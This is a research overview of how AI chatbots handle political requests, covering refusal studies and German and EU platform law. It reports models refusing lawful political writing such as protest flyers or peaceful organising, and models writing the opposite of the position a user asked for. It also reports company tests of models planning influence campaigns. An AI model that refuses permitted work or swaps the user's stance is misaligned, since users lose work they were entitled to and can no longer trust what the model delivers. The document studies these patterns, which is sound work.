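When models did answer, they were less likely to recommend supporting a restrictive government, but also more likely to answer that there was no good reason to protest against it. Llama 4 Maverick gave both kinds of answer. The models' written reasoning helps explain the contradiction. It mentioned risk in 57% of 232 answers that found no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, compared with 12% for permissive governments. It is fair to warn users about risk, but there can still be good reasons for a dangerous protest.

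These averages depend heavily on the few models that answered most often. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a favourable answer about China's leadership all 60 times, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its answers. Grok 4 Fast was favourable to China's leaders in 2% of its answers and to America's in 3%, so it may tend to answer unfavourably about governments in general, although 49% of its answers about Taiwan's leaders were favourable.

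The last two requests were for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing it. Models refused 94% of these requests for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused least often, at 72% and 73%. Gemini 3 Flash argued for violence in 46% of cases, sometimes citing the right to revolution or the old doctrine of tyrannicide. A philosophy student might reasonably want that essay, so not all of these answers were failures of Google's safeguards.

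Grok 4 Fast was the only model that clearly treated violent requests about restrictive and permissive places differently. It refused 89% of those about restrictive places and 61% of those about permissive ones, although it had written every ordinary flyer.

### An argument but not a Facebook post

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, tested models on domestic controversies. For its report *"That Violates My Policies"*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) sent 64 prompts to each of eight models in August and September 2025. The topics included transgender athletes, reparations for slavery, Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election and the origin of COVID-19. They asked for the arguments behind a view in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40.

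They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it did what the user wanted and added counterarguments. They also scored each company's rules, with more points meaning better protection for speech.

| Model | Arguments written | Facebook posts written | Score for rules (of 16) | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 11 | 1 |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 3 | 5 |
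| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 2 | 8 |

Every model from an American or European company wrote all the arguments, and all of them except Grok refused some of the posts. A user could therefore get a list of points against transgender athletes in women's sport, but perhaps not a post making the same points. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues suggest that companies are warier of text that looks like advocacy. The Board's flyers and limericks suggest something similar, since a flyer is closer to political action than a poem.

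The overall ranking is a poor guide to what a model will write. It combines 27 questions worth up to 66 points, and only 16 of those points depend on the models' answers to the prompts. The rest are for things like a public commitment to free speech, openness about training and help for users who want to learn about AI. Mistral's model tied for second on the prompts but came sixth overall. GPT-5 came second overall despite refusing about a third of the posts.

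The scores for rules hardly predict the scores for answers either. Grok came first and Qwen last on both. Among the other six, Anthropic had the best score for its rules and the worst for its answers.

This mismatch makes sense partly because Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined rules on hate speech and disinformation, not on campaigning. They asked whether each rule was clear, served a legitimate aim and was no stricter than necessary, which are the tests that international human rights law applies to states. Most companies did badly because their rules were vague and did not explain what harm they were meant to prevent. xAI probably did well largely because it had no specific rules on either subject. A vague rule lets a company refuse a great deal, but the company might not do so.

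The models accepted a larger share of prompts than in the think tank's first test in February 2024. Anthropic's share rose from 36% to 73%, Google's from 46% to 91% and OpenAI's from 71% to 80%. The prompts changed between the two tests, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The team also sent each prompt only once, and the difference between 93% and 85% of the posts is three posts.

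A model can also write the opposite of what the user asked for. In a companion chapter to the study by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Greene and Shapiro of Princeton University turned 50 news headlines into 264 questions and asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no" to each. No model refused outright. But when asked for a social media post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time. Grok 4 did so 6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3%.

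Some of these reversals look political. When asked for a post accusing China of destabilising the Middle East, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that China strictly follows international law. GPT-4o usually argued for free speech when asked for posts against it, though only five questions tested this. In other cases the request was simply odd, such as one for a post arguing that event organisers should care less about safety.

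Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to judge which side each post took, and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time. Reversal rates of 3% or 6% could therefore be entirely judging errors, but a rate of 22% is harder to explain that way. A user who reads the post will usually notice a reversal, but someone who has connected the model to an automatic posting tool may publish the opposite of their own opinion.

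All these researchers used APIs, and ordinary apps may be stricter. According to Circumvention Corpus, an online collection of research summaries, the paper *Dual Standards* (2026) tested 100 sensitive statements on Gemini and ChatGPT. One automated judge detected moderation in 18% of answers from the web interfaces, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from ChatGPT's. A different judge detected it in 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers. Both judges detected more moderation on the web, but the figures varied far more between judges, who differed on what counts as moderation, than between web and API. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues had found no significant difference between web and API, though they compared only 12 prompts per model.

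### Chinese models and requests about China

In the think tank's test, only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments. All their refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs and Xi Jinping's hold on power. One could object that a cautious model from any country might avoid such unusually grave subjects.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) addressed this objection in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by making the same requests about different places. Their prompts named Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented cities, and otherwise differed only in the word for the government. All of them concerned lawful, peaceful activity. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity took place in China. General caution about politics can't explain this difference, because the political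 activity was the same in each place.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether the request involved organising people or only expressing an opinion, and whether it supported or opposed the government. Organising mattered more than the position on the government. Chinese models tended to refuse help with mobilising people even when the plan was a peaceful campaign in favour of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, with censors often leaving harsh criticism online but removing posts that might bring people together.

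The models' answers did not match that pattern exactly, since the models also refused some criticism that involved no organising. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the models more often changed the subject instead of refusing openly, so a count of plain refusals would leave out those answers.

It is less certain that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general. Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese and four American models on harmful requests, some political and some not. The Chinese models were more reluctant to answer than the American ones, and this gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests. But randomly shuffling the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models produces a difference at least that large 24% of the time. The result also changed with the choice of models.

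Researchers disagree about whether the country matters. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 refused political content that had hardly any malicious intent, but that the country had no effect on refusals. Its prompts came from existing controversial or censored material, so the texts about different countries also differed in many other ways. Liu and colleagues changed only a few words, so their finding is more convincing for Chinese models.

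The evidence on China is mixed for American models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Ten treated these much like other political claims. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to work with the claims about China (83%) than with harmless political ones (70%), so its caution seems to have been about politics generally rather than China in particular.

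That result differs sharply from Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal of every request for a flyer against Xi. Anthropic may have corrected the problem in the newer model, or the newer model may accept a factual statement about China but still refuse to write a protest flyer. Finding out would require giving both models the same task.

### What the companies test themselves

Anthropic published much better results in April 2026. It gave its models 600 prompts about elections, half of them harmful, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with about one mistake. These scores do not contradict the Board's, because the models were newer and the prompts were about elections, not about leaders like Xi and the Thai king who do not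 have to win them.

Unlike most of the outside studies, this test compares a model directly with its company's policy, and it counts needless refusals as errors. But Anthropic wrote the policy, the prompts and the definition of an appropriate answer. A perfect score may mean the model follows the rules well or the prompts were easy. A true but one-sided leaflet, like the one about the hospital vote, would be a harder case because people would disagree about whether the model should write it.

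Anthropic also simulated long conversations in which someone tries to build an influence operation step by step. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90%. These failures matter more than they would with ordinary users, because a propagandist who gets a refusal can start again. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch some of the misuse that the models allow.

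In another test, Anthropic let models plan and run influence campaigns with nobody prompting them. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic believes they would still need a lot of human direction in practice. Only the first result measures whether the models will do this work for a customer, because the test without safeguards measures what they can do.

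Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 at 96%. A model loses points if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Anthropic has published the method and data, so outsiders can repeat the test or change it. But a model that treats the American left and right alike could still treat countries differently, for example by refusing to criticise Xi.

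OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT for political bias can't measure whether people follow OpenAI's usage rules. A neutral model could write ten thousand campaign texts for each party, all of which would break the rule against scaled campaign messaging.

### How far does the written policy predict the answer?

A provider's policy is a fairly good guide to how its models answer requests that most providers plainly forbid, such as praise of political violence, but a poor guide to how they answer requests for lawful criticism of politicians. Google has one usage policy for its generative AI, so the policy cannot explain why Gemini 3 Pro refused to write 30% of the flyers and limericks about restrictive places while Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

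A model may also follow a rule that its provider has dropped, because customers can keep using models trained under the old policy. Until September 2025, Anthropic banned promoting any political candidate, party, issue or position. The Board tested a version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 5 August 2025, when the ban was still in force, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from two weeks after it ended. In March 2026, the older model refused 47.5% of the requests about four democracies and the newer one refused 7.5%. The policy change is only a plausible explanation for this gap, since the two models differ in other ways.

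The old ban did not reliably stop Claude either. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in the ban's last days or weeks. They asked for 40 Facebook posts, most of which the ban forbade if read literally, and the model wrote 23. Someone who relied on the model's answers would have thought the posts were allowed, even though the policy gave reason to expect refusals.

Answers can also change while the policy stays the same. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) regularly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. Few political requests are more harmless, and refusal rates ranged from only 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1, as OpenAI had said it would.

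Other changes came without an announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send such pills by post. Dai and colleagues treat the timing as a reason to investigate, because they could not see what OpenAI had changed or why.

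A behaviour document ought to predict answers better than a usage policy, because it describes the model's conduct rather than the user's. *SpecEval* (2025) offers a way to check this by generating test prompts from individual statements in a company's own document. A test like this could show whether refusing a flyer violated OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution, which neither the Board nor the think tank tried to find out.

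The outside researchers sent single requests and judged each answer separately, so they could not test rules about scale. To find out whether OpenAI enforces its ban on scaled campaign messaging, someone would have to run something like a real campaign through an ordinary account and see whether OpenAI closed the account.

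## What does German law require of a company's own speech rules?

German law lets a company ban political speech that the state could not punish, if the company promises to tell users what they did wrong and let them respond. The courts established this rule in disputes over Facebook posts. No German court seems to have ruled on a banned chatbot account or a refused prompt, so these cases apply to AI providers only by analogy.

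### A statute that relied on private rules

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) came into force on 1 October 2017 and covered social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. *Zur gesetzlichen Regulierung sozialer Medien* (2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service, describes the Act's aim as faster and more thorough handling of complaints about hate crime and other criminal content. The Act listed existing crimes, such as defamation and incitement to hatred, and created no new ones. It covered false news only if the content met the definition of a listed crime.

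A network had to remove obviously criminal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other criminal posts generally within seven days. It could be fined up to 50 million euros for failing to maintain a proper system for this, but the Act had no fine for deleting too much.

When someone reported a post under the Act, Facebook first checked it against its own Community Standards. If the post broke them, Facebook deleted it worldwide without having to decide whether it was a crime in Germany. If the post passed, Facebook then checked it against the Act and blocked it only in Germany if it was criminal. YouTube also checked its own rules first. The private rules were also broader than the criminal law. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparenzbericht Juli 2021* (2021), one of the reports that the Act required, mentions a ban on bullying and harassment of any kind alongside the company's ban on unlawful content.

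So a network could often meet a statutory deadline by applying a rule of its own. It is hard to say how often this happened, because the reports were incomplete. In 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook 2 million euros for leaving out many complaints. Facebook had counted complaints sent through a special, hard-to-find form, but not those made with the ordinary reporting button.

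### Did the networks delete too much?

Critics expected networks to delete lawful posts as a precaution, which is the collateral censorship that Balkin describes. The networks' reports for the first half of 2018 show at least that they did not delete every item that drew a complaint. YouTube removed about 27% of some 215,000 reported items, Facebook about 21% of 1,704, and Twitter about 11% of some 265,000.

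These rates are weak evidence of whether the deletions were right. If nearly all the complaints to Twitter were baseless, even 11% would be too many. Measuring over-removal would have required a sample of the deleted posts and a lawyer's opinion on each. Researchers had no legal right to information from the networks until February 2022, two years before most of the Act stopped applying. Users had no statutory right to a review of a deletion until a 2021 amendment created one.

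Facebook did delete some lawful posts, including the two that led to the most important German rulings on the subject. But it deleted them under its own ban on hate speech and might have done so without the Act. Justiz NRW (2021), a report on the website of North Rhine-Westphalia's justice ministry, discusses fears that community standards themselves lead to over-blocking and predicts that the problem will continue under the EU's then-planned Digital Services Act (DSA).

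### What is left of the Act

The DSA displaced most of the NetzDG on 17 February 2024. The NetzDG's 24-hour and seven-day deadlines are gone, and the main duty that remains is for a network to name someone in Germany who can accept legal documents on its behalf. Since 14 May 2024, Germany has had a companion law to the DSA, the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz, which mainly settles who enforces the DSA there and with what powers. The lead authority is a coordinator within the Federal Network Agency, which also oversees telecommunications. The coordinator can demand information, search business premises, seize evidence, and order a company to end a violation or face penalty payments.

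Parliament wrote the NetzDG for social networks, where users share content with other users or the public. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a flyer isn't sharing it with anyone, and if that person then posted it on Facebook, the Act applied to Facebook, not OpenAI. The threat of a 50-million-euro fine under the Act therefore can't explain why a chatbot refuses to write about a politician.

The German states' media treaty comes a little closer to political uses of AI. It requires social networks to make sure automated accounts carry a label, which would affect a campaign that let a chatbot post on its behalf. But this duty, too, falls on the network, not on the company whose model writes the posts.

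### Two posts about migrants

In August 2018, a Facebook user wrote that migrants could murder and rape in Germany and nobody cared. Another user commented on a video of a person with a migrant background refusing to be checked by a policewoman, writing that such people would never integrate and could only murder, steal and riot. Facebook deleted both posts and temporarily stopped the users from posting, commenting or using Messenger. Both users sued. Lawfare notes that they could do so because German law has no broad equivalent of Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from many lawsuits.

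German courts at first gave contradictory answers. In 2019, Berlin's highest regional court said that YouTube had to make sure it did not remove permissible opinions. A year later, the appeal court in Nuremberg held that a network could require its users to be moderate and objective. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, settled the matter on 29 July 2021 in two Facebook cases (III ZR 179/20 and III ZR 192/20). *Deplatforming auf Grund von Nutzungsregeln der Anbieter von Social Media-Plattformen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022) cites the two earlier decisions and quotes much of the Federal Court's ruling.

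The court first found that Facebook's terms applied to the users because they had clicked "I agree" in a pop-up window. But these were standard terms, which one side writes in advance and the other can only accept or reject. Under section 307 of the German Civil Code, such a term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other side, contrary to good faith.

The Code does not define "unreasonably", so judges look to the constitution when interpreting it. Basic rights protect citizens mainly against the state, but since 1958 they have also guided German judges in disputes between private parties. In the case decided that year, Erich Lüth, the head of Hamburg's press office, had called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, the director of a notorious Nazi propaganda film. The production company sued, and a Hamburg court found the boycott call unlawful under the Civil Code. The Federal Constitutional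 Court overturned that decision because the lower court had ignored Lüth's freedom of expression. Lawyers call this influence on private disputes the indirect effect of basic rights. Judges apply it mostly when interpreting open-ended terms such as "good faith", whose meaning they have to supply.

The indirect effect can be strong. In 2015, the Constitutional Court allowed a protest called "Beer-can flash mob for freedom" on private land that was open to the public. It said that, depending on the circumstances, a private owner's duties may come close to or even equal the state's.

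The two Facebook users could therefore argue that Facebook, with its huge audience, should have to tolerate whatever the state must tolerate. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed. It accepted that Facebook dominated its market, that switching was hard and that, for part of the population, access to Facebook largely determined whether they could take part in social life. But in the court's view, Facebook offered an important way to communicate on the internet rather than access to the internet itself, so it did not run the basic infrastructure of communication as the state postal service once had.

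Facebook also had rights. It had a business interest in keeping the tone civil, since users and advertisers might otherwise leave, and an interest in avoiding liability, including under the NetzDG. The court even treated the removal of a post as an expression of Facebook's own opinion. Other users had an interest in respectful debate. The court concluded that a network may forbid legal speech, delete it and temporarily block its author.

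Facebook still lost, because its terms gave it these powers without matching duties. The court held that reasonable terms had to require the company to tell users about a deletion at least afterwards and about a planned block beforehand. The company also had to give its reasons, let the user respond and then make a new decision. Facebook's terms included none of these duties, so the clauses on deleting posts and blocking accounts were void. The court had no objection to a ban on hate speech as such, but Facebook had to restore both posts. In one of the cases, the court also ordered Facebook not to delete the post or block the user if she published it again.

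According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021), Facebook's lawyer said that holding a hearing before every block would be "completely impractical", but the company welcomed the finding that it could enforce its own guidelines. Betriebs-Berater's *Facebook* (2021), a commentary in a German business law journal, remarks that Facebook had lost both cases but could live with the result quite well. It could fix its terms and go on deleting the same posts.

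Etteldorf (2021), in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*, notes that the NetzDG had safeguards only for certain kinds of illegal content. The rulings gave similar protection to users whose posts were legal but broke Facebook's rules.

### A suspended chatbot account

If OpenAI closed the account of a volunteer in Leipzig who had used ChatGPT to write fifty versions of a leaflet for a mayoral candidate, much of the reasoning about Facebook would seem to apply.

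German law would probably apply to the volunteer's contract with OpenAI, because the volunteer is a consumer. *Hassredevorwurf* (BGH, 2021), one of the two Facebook rulings, held that a consumer's contract with the network is governed by the law of the user's home country, even without a clause choosing that law. A political consultancy that rents a model through the API is not a consumer, and its contract may specify another country's law. Someone who uses the model through another firm's app has no contract with OpenAI and would have to complain to that firm.

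A usage policy is also a set of standard terms. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging would probably survive review, since it applies to every party and OpenAI has a plausible business interest in keeping its product out of election scandals. A rule against campaigning for one particular party would be much harder to defend.

OpenAI's sanctions look more vulnerable because the company says only that it "may" notify users and give reasons, whereas the Federal Court of Justice required an obligation. In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026), the Munich appeal court (OLG München) likewise held a social network's clauses void because they provided no binding procedure for hearing the user. A company could therefore explain every ban and still lose if its terms left it free not to, and the volunteer might get the account back without a judge deciding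 whether fifty leaflets are too many.

The Munich court also treated the permanent closure of an account as termination for cause, so the company has to prove it had a good reason. An AI provider would have to show what the volunteer had done, and a classifier's score might not be enough. The provider could instead try to end the contract with ordinary notice. The Nuremberg court said in 2020 that a network may do this when a contract has no fixed term, but it left open how much notice the network must give and whether it needs an objective reason.

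Vague wording would also help the volunteer. heise online's *Higher Regional Court* reports a 2025 case in which a video platform had blocked a user's channels for supposedly evading an earlier sanction. The appeal court in Bamberg found the block invalid because courts must read unclear standard terms in the way most favourable to the customer. OpenAI gives no number at which campaigning becomes "scaled", so a court might well decide that fifty leaflets, each read by a person before it went out, were allowed.

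A ban from ChatGPT restricts free expression much less than a ban from Facebook, since switching to another service is easy. But OpenAI's competing interests are also weaker, because a draft in a private chat disturbs nobody, whereas Facebook had to consider the other users who would read the posts. Section 307 also applies to companies without market power. A German court would therefore probably require the provider to give users reasons and a chance to respond, though it might let the provider act first in urgent cases, such as an ongoing influence operation.

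### Who answers for what a model writes?

German courts have ruled on false statements by AI systems, and the leading political case concerns Grok. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns, with the claim that a high share of its funds came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and went to court.

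On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a claim about Campact that Grok had posted (LG Hamburg, 2025). Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true, but it offered no evidence when given the chance to respond. The court held xAI responsible even though an AI had written the post, because xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. The court also reasoned that users would take the statements especially seriously because Grok described them as based on facts. xAI faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros each time it repeats the claim.

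On 28 May 2026, a Munich court went further and held Google directly responsible for a false statement in its AI overview (LG München I, 2026). When people searched Google for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", the overview said the shop was known for dishonest practices. It had mixed up the publisher with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. Google argued that users could check the links. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it, and that few people would want an overview if they had to verify every sentence.

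The Munich court also refused to treat Google as a host of other people's content, a status that would have protected it from liability under the DSA. The plaintiffs were publishers, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to an overview containing a made-up criminal record for a candidate.

In both cases, the company showed the text to people who wanted information. Neither court had to consider a user who asks for a draft and then publishes it under their own name. If the volunteer's leaflet contains a lie about the mayor, the volunteer is clearly responsible for distributing it. Whether the AI provider shares that responsibility is still an open question.

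### Why a refused prompt is harder

If ChatGPT refused to write the leaflet, the volunteer could not rely on the 2021 rulings in the same way. Those rulings struck down contract clauses, and a refusal might not be based on any clause, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the flyers against Xi Jinping. It might instead come from a habit the model picked up in training, which a court can't declare void as it can a written rule.

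The volunteer could argue instead that OpenAI had broken its contract by not delivering what it sold. But providers promise access to a model, not a particular text. German courts also generally don't use section 307 to review the part of a contract that defines the main service. Gym customers, for example, can use it to challenge an unfair cancellation clause but not to demand that the gym add a swimming pool.

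Remedying a refusal would also be awkward, because a court would have to order the company to produce a political text, whereas Facebook only had to restore posts that users had already written. The Hamburg and Munich decisions could even help the company, because they support the argument that a model's output is the provider's own speech. That argument is weaker for a leaflet that appears under a candidate's name.

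Some of the 2021 procedure could still carry over. When a classifier blocks or steers a reply, the provider could tell the user, name the rule behind the intervention and offer a review. That would be harder when the model itself refuses, because there may be no specific rule behind the refusal.

Unequal treatment may give users their best argument. In 2018, the Constitutional Court held that those who open a football stadium to the general public may not exclude individual fans without an objective reason. A Chinese dissident in Berlin could argue that a model open to everyone should not write flyers against Trump but refuse to write them against Xi. But the stadium ruling depended on how much the exclusion affected a person's participation in social life, and the dissident could have had another model write the flyer. The Federal Court of Justice also considered equal treatment in the Facebook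 case and found no violation.

For now, German law gives providers more reason to refuse than to write. xAI risks a fine if Grok repeats the claim about Campact, while no known German ruling has penalised a provider for declining to discuss a political organisation. The pressure is limited, since the Hamburg injunction concerns a false statement of fact and a leaflet can fiercely attack a mayor without making one. But a provider whose model can't reliably tell true accusations from false ones may be safest if the model makes none.

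## What does the EU's Digital Services Act demand of AI providers?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which replaced most of Germany's NetzDG, requires AI providers to publish clear rules and enforce them proportionately for any product that counts as an online intermediary. From January 2027, OpenAI must also assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections and free expression. But the DSA probably gives users no right to an explanation or a review when ChatGPT refuses to write a leaflet for them. EU lawmakers finished the DSA in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and wrote it for companies that carry, store or find other people's content.

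### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission published the figure without endorsing OpenAI's method of counting. ChatGPT would fall below the threshold only if OpenAI had overcounted by a factor of about three and a half.

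The category of very large online search engines had previously contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that the Commission had signalled the designation in July. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's brief published reasoning that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web", which makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

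The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, which is January 2027 according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with Ireland's media regulator, because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its global annual revenue. OpenAI could challenge the designation in the EU courts, as Amazon and Zalando did with theirs.

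ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine does not extend to other products that run on OpenAI's models, such as a speechwriting app that uses a model through the API. But a chatbot inside a service that the Commission has already designated can come under the same duties without its own designation. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and the recommender systems of X, the social network where Grok answers users.

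### Which duties apply to which services

The DSA imposes more duties on some kinds of service than on others. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces the 2022 text, which starts with intermediary services. These transmit or store information that their users provide. Hosting services, such as cloud storage, store this information at the user's request. Online platforms, such as social networks, are hosting services that also spread the information to the public. Search engines are intermediary services too, but lawmakers did not settle whether they are also hosting services.

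| Article | Duty | Services that owe it | Does it bind a search engine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Publish clear rules and enforce them proportionately | All intermediary services | Yes |
| 15 | Report every year on content moderation | All intermediary services except small firms | Yes |
| 16 | Let anyone report illegal content | Hosting services | Only if it is also a hosting service |
| 17 | Give users reasons for restrictions | Hosting services | Only if it is also a hosting service |
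| 20 | Handle complaints free of charge, with qualified staff in charge | Online platforms except small firms | No |
| 21 | Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | Online platforms except small firms | No |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks to society | Very large platforms and search engines | If very large |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Very large platforms and search engines | If very large |
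| 39 | Keep a public archive of advertisements | Very large platforms and search engines that show ads | If very large |
| 40 | Give regulators and researchers access to data | Very large platforms and search engines | If very large |

OpenAI must therefore tell the public a good deal about ChatGPT as a whole. It owes individual users much less, at least for the search function, because the DSA's main individual rights, in Articles 17, 20 and 21, may not apply to search engines.

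### Clear rules, proportionately enforced

Article 14 requires a company to set out in its terms any restrictions on the information that users provide, and to describe the tools it uses to enforce them, including algorithms and human review. The language must be clear and unambiguous. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging does not obviously meet this standard, because OpenAI defines the term only in a help article and gives no threshold for what counts as scaled.

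OpenAI would struggle to argue that a help article isn't part of its terms, because the DSA defines terms as every clause that governs the contract with users, whatever its name or form. If the article governs what campaigns may do, OpenAI must inform users of significant changes to it, and a note that the page changed a few days ago would be a poor way to do that. Very large services must also publish their terms in the official languages of every member state where they operate, so from January a volunteer in Riga should be able to read the campaign rules in Latvian.

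The fourth paragraph of Article 14, which matters most for political speech, requires companies to act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" when they apply and enforce their restrictions, with due regard to users' freedom of expression. If OpenAI closed the account of the volunteer in Leipzig who wrote fifty versions of a leaflet, the volunteer could argue that a warning would have been enough, or that OpenAI had ignored another party doing the same thing.

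Challenging the ban itself would be harder, because the paragraph mentions applying and enforcing restrictions, not writing them. Recital 47 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) goes a little further and also covers the design of restrictions, which should be neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. But recital 45 starts from the company's freedom of contract, and recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's articles, cannot create duties that the articles do not contain. A ban that applied to only one political party would probably fail, while one that treats every party alike has a good chance of surviving, much as under German contract law.

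### Reasons and complaints

Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends an account over content the user provided must give "a clear and specific statement of reasons". It has to name the rule, explain how the user broke it, set out the facts, disclose any use of automated detection and tell the user how to contest the decision. The explanation is due by the day the restriction begins. OpenAI says it "may" notify users and give reasons, which is much less than Article 17 requires.

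The article does not require providers to give reasons for restricting deceptive high-volume commercial content, by which lawmakers mainly meant spam from bots and fake accounts. Fifty honest leaflets for a mayoral candidate are neither deceptive nor commercial. Even a campaign that had plainly broken OpenAI's rule on scale would still have a right to reasons.

The Act requires more of online platforms than of other hosting services. A user suspended from a social network has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision on the complaint solely to software. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though that body can't impose a solution.

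Whether these duties apply to ChatGPT depends on which part of it someone uses. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform*, published half a year before the designation, that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts. Users can return to old conversations and continue them, so by using the service they implicitly ask it to store what they wrote. This argument seems right for an ordinary account with a visible chat history, and the classification would entitle the Leipzig volunteer to reasons for a suspension.

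Private chats don't make ChatGPT an online platform, because nobody else sees them. But paying users can also make custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions or documents, and publish them for anyone with an account to find. That might make ChatGPT a platform. If the volunteer published one called "Ask our candidate" and OpenAI removed it under its ban on campaign chatbots, the volunteer could probably demand reasons, file a complaint and go to an outside body. OpenAI might answer that public GPTs are only a minor feature of ChatGPT, which would exempt them if they also couldn't technically work without the main service. If the volunteer asked for a leaflet in a private chat and ChatGPT refused, none of these rights would clearly apply.

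Users in Germany can probably still rely on the Federal Court of Justice's Facebook rulings. The DSA generally prevents member states from adding their own requirements on matters it covers, but it leaves EU consumer law intact, including the directive on unfair contract terms. The German rulings are stricter about timing because they require notice before a block, while a statement under Article 17 may arrive with the block.

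### Is a refused prompt "content moderation"?

The DSA's reporting duties, and part of Article 14, concern content moderation. Article 3 defines this as what an intermediary does to detect and address user-provided information that is illegal or breaks the intermediary's terms. The definition includes steps that make the information less available and steps that stop users from providing it, and it gives account suspension as an example. OpenAI evidently accepts that suspending accounts is content moderation, since its DSA report counts suspensions.

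A classifier that blocks a prompt also fits fairly well. The user provided the prompt, the software compared it with a rule, and OpenAI stopped it from having any effect. The same goes for an uploaded photograph of a prime minister that the image generator's monitor rejects.

It is much less clear that a refusal by the model fits. When ChatGPT declines to write a leaflet, the user can still read the prompt in the chat. Only the leaflet is missing, and the user never provided it. There may also be no rule behind the refusal, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the flyers against Xi Jinping, in which case the request is not "incompatible" with any term.

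The definition can arguably be read more broadly. It covers automated activities and introduces its list of aims with "in particular", so the list isn't complete. A company that trains a model to decline forbidden requests is also addressing breaches of its terms, only earlier than a social network would. But this argument works only for refusals that follow a rule. Oddly, users would then have more protection against a refusal that OpenAI had announced than against one it never intended.

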